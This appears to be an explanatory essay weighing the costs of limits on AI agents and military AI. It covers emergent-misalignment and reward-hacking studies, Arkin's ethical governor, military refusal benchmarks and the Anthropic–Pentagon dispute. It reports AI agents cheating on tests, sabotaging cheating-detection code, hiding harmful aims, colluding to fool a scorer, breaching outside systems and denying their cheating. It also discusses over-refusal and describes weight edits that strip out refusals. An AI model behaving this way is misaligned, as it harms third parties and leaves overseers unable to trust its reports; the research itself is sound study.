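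Vaid controlled what each agent saw, so the experiments are better evidence about cause than anything available on soldiers who witness crimes. But the agents copied the same general kind of misconduct they saw, cheating on a test, so the experiments do not show that agents progress from cheating to something worse. An agent that sees a cheat accepted may also conclude that its user wants it to cheat.

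*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and co-authors, suggests that training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked it questions that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of 48 questions, the rate was about 6%.

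As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but in these examples the user had requested it for a computer security class. That copy showed almost no misalignment elsewhere, so the flawed code alone does not explain the effect. The first copy seems to have learned something broader from examples of an assistant that harms people who trust it.

Betley and his co-authors chose the bad examples deliberately, and few developers would train a model on only sabotaged code. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined a more realistic case. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where they knew cheating would work.

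The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, its private reasoning involved hiding harmful aims behind a friendly reply. An agent that sabotages its developer's project is less capable for that developer, however well it scores on coding tests.

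Anthropic tried several remedies. The most obvious one, stopping the cheating, also prevents the other misbehaviour that follows from it. Ordinary training on people's preferences worked only partly. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled this training but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Telling the model during the coding training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

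With this remedy, as with the computer security class, permission changed what the model learned from the same act. A model that cheats with permission does not learn to see itself as one that breaks rules. A developer who forbids cheating but keeps rewarding it may therefore do more damage than one who openly allows it. The Brereton inquiry found a similar pattern among soldiers, who went from telling lies that were tolerated to hiding murder.

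Permitting cheating may limit its spread to worse misconduct but make cheating itself more common, since Vaid found that agents copied accepted cheats even more readily than rejected ones. Anthropic's finding came from changing the model through training, while Vaid changed only what finished models saw during a task.

Neither training study shows how often this happens in ordinary development. The documents about cheating helped Anthropic's model discover the loopholes, and the researchers picked tasks that were vulnerable to cheating. But Faisal reports that in further Anthropic research, published in August 2026, cheating learned in training again led to more serious misbehaviour.

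### What violations cost developers

In 2026 agents also broke rules outside the laboratory. The best-known case began with a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, and agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion, and OpenAI could no longer trust the test to measure what its agents could do. OpenAI later designed its test for unauthorized actions with this incident in mind.

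In June an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The political reaction was therefore out of proportion to the immediate damage, and stricter rules could affect what OpenAI can sell in Australia, including agents not involved in the breach.

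In its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension makes it harder to measure how well agents do jobs that require the web, which are a large part of what customers want from them. It ruled out every action on the live internet, far more than the few that agents would have given up by following a rule.

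These cases show what can happen after a violation, but they don't show the average effect, because developers and journalists hear mainly about violations that someone noticed. An agent that breaks a rule without being caught may save its user time. None of the companies has published an estimate of its losses, so nobody can compare them with the value of the work that the same agents finished by breaking rules.

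Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 user complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of the incidents as doing no real damage, 38.1% as causing minor, recoverable losses, 17.1% as significant, and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the reports. The true share of serious incidents is probably lower, because people are more likely to complain about a deleted database than about a misplaced file.

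Agents that are dishonest about breaking rules make more work for users. Constantin (July 2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. If an agent's reports are unreliable, someone has to check its work, and checking can take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

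### When a rule stops useful work

Rules can also make agents do too little. An agent may stop at a warning it could properly have ignored, or leave out part of a task because it wrongly treats that part as unauthorized. This resembles over-refusal in chatbots, but it can waste more time, since an agent may give up hours into a job.

Tests of cheating can miss excessive caution. Gray Swan's headline figure counts runs in which the agent cheated, so an agent that did nothing would score a perfect 0%. It would also get a perfect score on OpenAI's test of unauthorized actions. GPT-6.2 Astra probably doesn't avoid cheating mainly by giving up, since it scores high on the Intelligence Index. But the index does not measure whether it is too cautious in the situations Gray Swan created.

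Overeagerness is the largest category of user complaints in Reward Hacking in the Wild, with 43.4% of the reports. But the collection is about misbehaviour, and none of the categories it lists covers agents that stopped too early, so it can't show which mistake is more common.

GPT-6.2 Sol seldom cheats, but there is some evidence that it leaves work out. It scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Artificial Analysis coding index, mainly because of a 14-point drop on a test of questions about software, where it more often left out key facts. Training for honesty or restraint might have caused this, but so might training the model to give shorter answers.

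How much a rule costs also depends on whose losses one counts. Suppose an agent needs storage space and finds a large file that belongs to another team. There is a 95% chance that nobody needs the file, and deleting it would save the agent's user 1 hour. If someone does need it, that team will spend 10 hours rebuilding it. With these invented numbers, the average effect of deleting the file on the whole company is:

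0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (1 − 10) = 0.5 hours saved

Suppose an agent can save its user an hour by deleting another team's file, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that the other team will have to rebuild it. If rebuilding takes 10 hours, a rule against deleting other teams' files wastes half an hour on average. If rebuilding takes 40 hours, deleting the file loses the company an average of one hour, so the rule is worth having. The break-even point is 20 hours. But the user saves an hour in every case, because the other team does the rebuilding, so an agent that follows the rule will always look less capable to that user.

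The agent could avoid most of this loss by asking the other team, which might take a few minutes during office hours. But people use agents partly so they can leave them to work alone, and an agent that asks at midnight may have to wait until morning for an answer.

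## Military AI with built-in limits

An AI-controlled weapon that breaks a rule may kill a bystander, so some engineers have tried to build the law of war into the weapon itself. Between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an *ethical governor* for autonomous weapons with funding from the US Army. Once sent on a mission, these weapons can choose and attack targets without further human input.

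### How the ethical governor works

The governor is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running at a safe speed. It sits between an autonomous weapon and the control program that proposes the weapon's actions. It can block or change an attack but cannot propose one.

It applies two kinds of rules. Prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys in a certain area, come only from the rules of engagement. Commanders can change the rules of engagement for each mission, but changing a rule based on the law of war takes special permission from two people. The governor checks a proposed attack in this order:

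1. The sensors report what the target is and how certain the identification is. If the certainty is below the mission's threshold, the machine may not fire, though it can move to get a better look.
2. The governor compares the facts, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", with every active prohibition. A single match blocks the attack.
3. At least one rule of engagement must require the attack. Otherwise the machine holds its fire, even if nothing forbids shooting.
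4. The governor takes the most effective weapon and looks for the release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If the harm is still too great, it tries a less effective weapon.
5. If no weapon is acceptable, the governor blocks the attack and tells the operator which rule was the obstacle.

In step 4, the harm it accepts depends on how important the target is. Arkin's prototype used these invented limits:

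| Importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral and its control program proposed an attack. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor allowed a 500-pound bomb and chose a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

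A smaller missile might also have spared the taxi. In the prototype's invented figures, the missile could harm civilians within 20 feet and the bomb within 2,000 feet, but the missile had only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. The governor stops at the first weapon whose expected harm is acceptable, so it never evaluated the missile. This design keeps harm below a ceiling while giving up as little military effect as possible, rather than minimizing harm.

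The demonstration showed that the governor could follow its own rules, but only on the assumption that the drone had identified its targets correctly, which is often the hardest part in a real war. The demonstration also didn't compare the drone with human crews or count how many legitimate targets would escape, so it can't show whether the governor makes a force more or less capable.

### Could machines behave better than soldiers?

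Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. His best reason is that a machine doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait, and if waiting is a mistake, the army loses only equipment. The main objection to the 2009 order to limit fire in Afghanistan was the danger to troops. Using a machine would remove much of that danger when the machine is the one under attack, but it would not help soldiers who are pinned down nearby and need its fire.

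Arkin also pointed out that machines feel no fear or anger, and cited the MHAT IV survey of American troops in Iraq as evidence of how people behave under stress. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Some believe this happened partly because the crew interpreted new information to fit what they expected. Arkin thinks machines could avoid this error too, and could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow.

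The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short of ethical standards, but it doesn't show that machines would do better. Anger seems to matter, since aggression had the strongest link with misconduct among soldiers in Iraq. But recent AI agents have cheated on tests and copied each other's cheating, so machines can break rules without having emotions. The governor's fixed rules would not change in this way, but the systems that supply its information could still make mistakes, and it would then apply a correct rule to the wrong target.

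Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) accepts that there is some merit in robots' freedom from fear and rage, but replies that emotions also restrain people from killing. If a child points a gun at a soldier, the law may allow the soldier to shoot, but he may think of his own children and look for another way to respond. Programmers could write a stricter rule for children, but they would have to foresee the situation. The report also warns that a dictator could use autonomous weapons against his own people, since soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd and machines would not. The governor would block such an attack only if the dictator left its rules unchanged.

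Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. This objection does not depend on how well the weapons perform, so better test results could not refute it.

### The problem of proportionality

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, divides the question of whether an attack is proportionate into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to reduce the harm, and the US military already had software for that. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all. If 200 children are in a school near the target, a better choice of bomb might kill 50 of them instead of all 200, but this doesn't show that the attack is justified.

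Arkin's governor leaves people to make most of the judgment about how much harm an attack may cause. They rate the target's importance before the mission, and a table converts that rating into a limit on harm. This is reasonable if the situation stays the same, but a target such as a convoy may become much less important within hours.

Sharkey adds that a strike may hurt the military objective by turning local people against the army. In Vietnam, bombing near villages strengthened the Viet Cong. The governor estimates casualties and damaged buildings but not how many people will join the enemy, so it could approve an attack that makes the war harder to win.

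His other main criticism is that the governor depends on other systems to distinguish civilians from fighters. The law defines a civilian largely as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer few criteria to encode. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2012, but recognizing a rifle isn't enough to determine whether the man holding it is a guerrilla or a farmer guarding his animals.

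In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls his work "baby-steps" and supports a moratorium on deploying lethal autonomous weapons until they meet international standards. He expects them to work first in narrow situations in wars between states, not in counterinsurgency, where fighters are hardest to tell from civilians.

### How often language models refuse military questions

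Armed forces also want to use language models to answer questions and help with planning. The limits on these models usually come from safety training designed for the public, so the models may refuse a soldier who has a legitimate reason to ask about explosives or terrorist tactics.

EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, tested how often this happens by putting 221 questions to 31 public models and three of its own (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*). US Army veterans wrote the questions and tried to make them realistic and common, but likely to trigger a refusal. The table shows some of the results. The rows don't add up to 100% because some replies were evasive, some were blank, and some admitted a lack of knowledge.

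| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

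Training a model for military use does not by itself remove refusals. An open OpenAI model refused 97.0% of the questions, and EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of it, refused almost as many. Grok refused twice as often when it reasoned before answering, so reasoning did not help it recognize legitimate requests.

The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates do not show how often a soldier would meet a refusal in ordinary work. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models on a different set of military questions, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7%. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of EdgeRunner's questions but answered 94.3% of the *ARMOR 2025* questions correctly.

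Refusals can be a serious problem even when the average rate is low. The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to concentrate on high-stakes subjects, such as when troops may open fire and how they should treat detainees. A safeguard meant to prevent harm could cause it in these cases, because a soldier who asks how to treat a prisoner lawfully and gets no answer may be more likely to break the law.

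EdgeRunner has a commercial reason to show that general models refuse too much. But it published its own 20B model's poor result, and three AI judges agreed on how to classify the replies at least 98.6% of the time. The models in both studies are older than the leading systems of late 2026, which may refuse more or less often.

### What removing the refusals did

FitzGerald and colleagues then tried to remove the refusals from EdgeRunner 20B by editing the model directly, without retraining it. They compared its internal calculations on harmful and harmless requests and took the average difference as the direction associated with refusal. With that direction scaled to length 1 and called r, they changed the model's weights, W, roughly as follows:

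new W = W − r(rᵀW)

This subtracts the part of the weights that pushes the model's calculations along r. It resembles the projection method that protects a model's skills during safety training, but its aim is to remove a behaviour. An automatic search tried thousands of settings for how strongly to edit each part of the model.

| Military questions answered | Average change on other military tasks | Average change on general tasks |
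|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (before editing) | – | – |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% (heaviest editing) | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Removing most of the refusals lowered the average score only slightly, but removing nearly all of them lowered it a lot. The effect also varied by skill. At the 69.5% setting, the truthfulness score fell by 13.0%, while the school maths score hardly changed. At the 93.1% setting, the score for questions about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 24.0%, but the score for cyber operations fell by only 4.0%. The model answered fewer questions after the heaviest editing than after moderate editing.

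This does not show that the original safety training made the model worse at military work. If the training had done so, removing the refusals might have raised the scores. The damage seems to come from a crude method, as do most of the losses from safety training. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend training military models without the safety examples that cause these refusals, while keeping safeguards that do not interfere with missions. This may work better, but they did not test it, and it is the kind of product their company would build.

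### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026 the US Defense Department stopped using Claude, one of the leading AI models, after a dispute about limits. Claude's developer, Anthropic, had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes a court's account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.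 On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government more often gives to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

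The department's argument was partly about capability. It wanted to use the models for every lawful purpose, and it feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so it would not perform tasks the department considered authorized and necessary. The appeals court found this fear reasonable. An army that plans around a model has good reason to worry if the supplier can change what the model will do.

Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In court it called the Pentagon's label arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic later argued the court had given Defense Secretary Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also said that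 Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

These arguments mainly concern rights and legal powers, but one also bears on effectiveness. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. CCIA, a technology industry association, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision increases uncertainty for contractors. If good suppliers avoid military work as a result, the armed forces could lose more than one model. The department could reply that a firm rule will attract suppliers who accept its terms.

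The courts have disagreed so far. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department can therefore keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defense work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree.

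The rulings concern what the government may do, so they don't show whether Anthropic's limits made American forces weaker. The dispute is also partly about who may set limits stricter than the law. Petraeus could revise the rules in Afghanistan himself, but the department could not revise its contract with Anthropic without the company's consent. Needing that consent would be a problem for commanders even if the limits were wise.

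### Three different costs

Limits can make a military model less useful to an army in three ways. The model may perform worse, it may refuse tasks it could do, or the army may lose access to it.

Suppose a headquarters has 100 legitimate tasks and a model that would complete 90 of them if it had no built-in limits. All figures here are invented.

| Effect of the limits | Tasks completed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
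| Safety training lowers the success rate from 90% to 88% | 88 | 2 |
| The model declines 5 tasks and completes 90% of the rest | 85.5 | 4.5 |
| The government excludes the supplier, and the next-best model completes 85% | 85 | 5 |

Experiments with language models suggest that better training can avoid much of the loss in skill. EdgeRunner 20B's main problem was that it declined tasks, and its developers could remove many of these refusals with only a small loss of skill. A developer can also reduce refusals by setting different limits for soldiers than for the public. Neither remedy would have settled the Anthropic dispute, because the two bans were contract terms that would have applied even if Claude had never refused a question.

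The loss from excluding Claude depends on what replaces it, not on how many tasks the limits affected. Anthropic banned two uses, but the department lost Claude for all the others too. The department would blame Anthropic for refusing its terms, and Anthropic would blame the department for choosing to exclude it. If the department can use OpenAI's best model instead, the loss of capability may be modest, since that model scored only slightly lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. But the index doesn't test military work or measure the effort of replacing software across the department and its contractors.

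### Possible gains

Built-in limits might also make a force more capable by preventing wrongful strikes. A system that compared the aim point with a map of hospitals might have stopped the mistaken American attack on the hospital in Kunduz. The research on civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq is good evidence that preventing such mistakes can have military value. But there is much less evidence that an ethical governor would prevent them, because Arkin tested his only in simulation.

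Operators might trust a machine more if they knew it would not fire on a hospital and could see why it had blocked an attack, but less if it refused to answer in an emergency. The two refusal studies counted replies and did not measure how soldiers reacted to them. Arkin hoped that machines working alongside soldiers would also report the soldiers' crimes, which could help in units where many would not report a comrade. But soldiers might resent a machine that informs on them and leave it behind.

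Allies could be more willing to share intelligence or bases with an army whose AI systems have limits the allies accept. The recent meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians makes this plausible, but it does not show that any ally has given or withheld help because of an AI system's limits.
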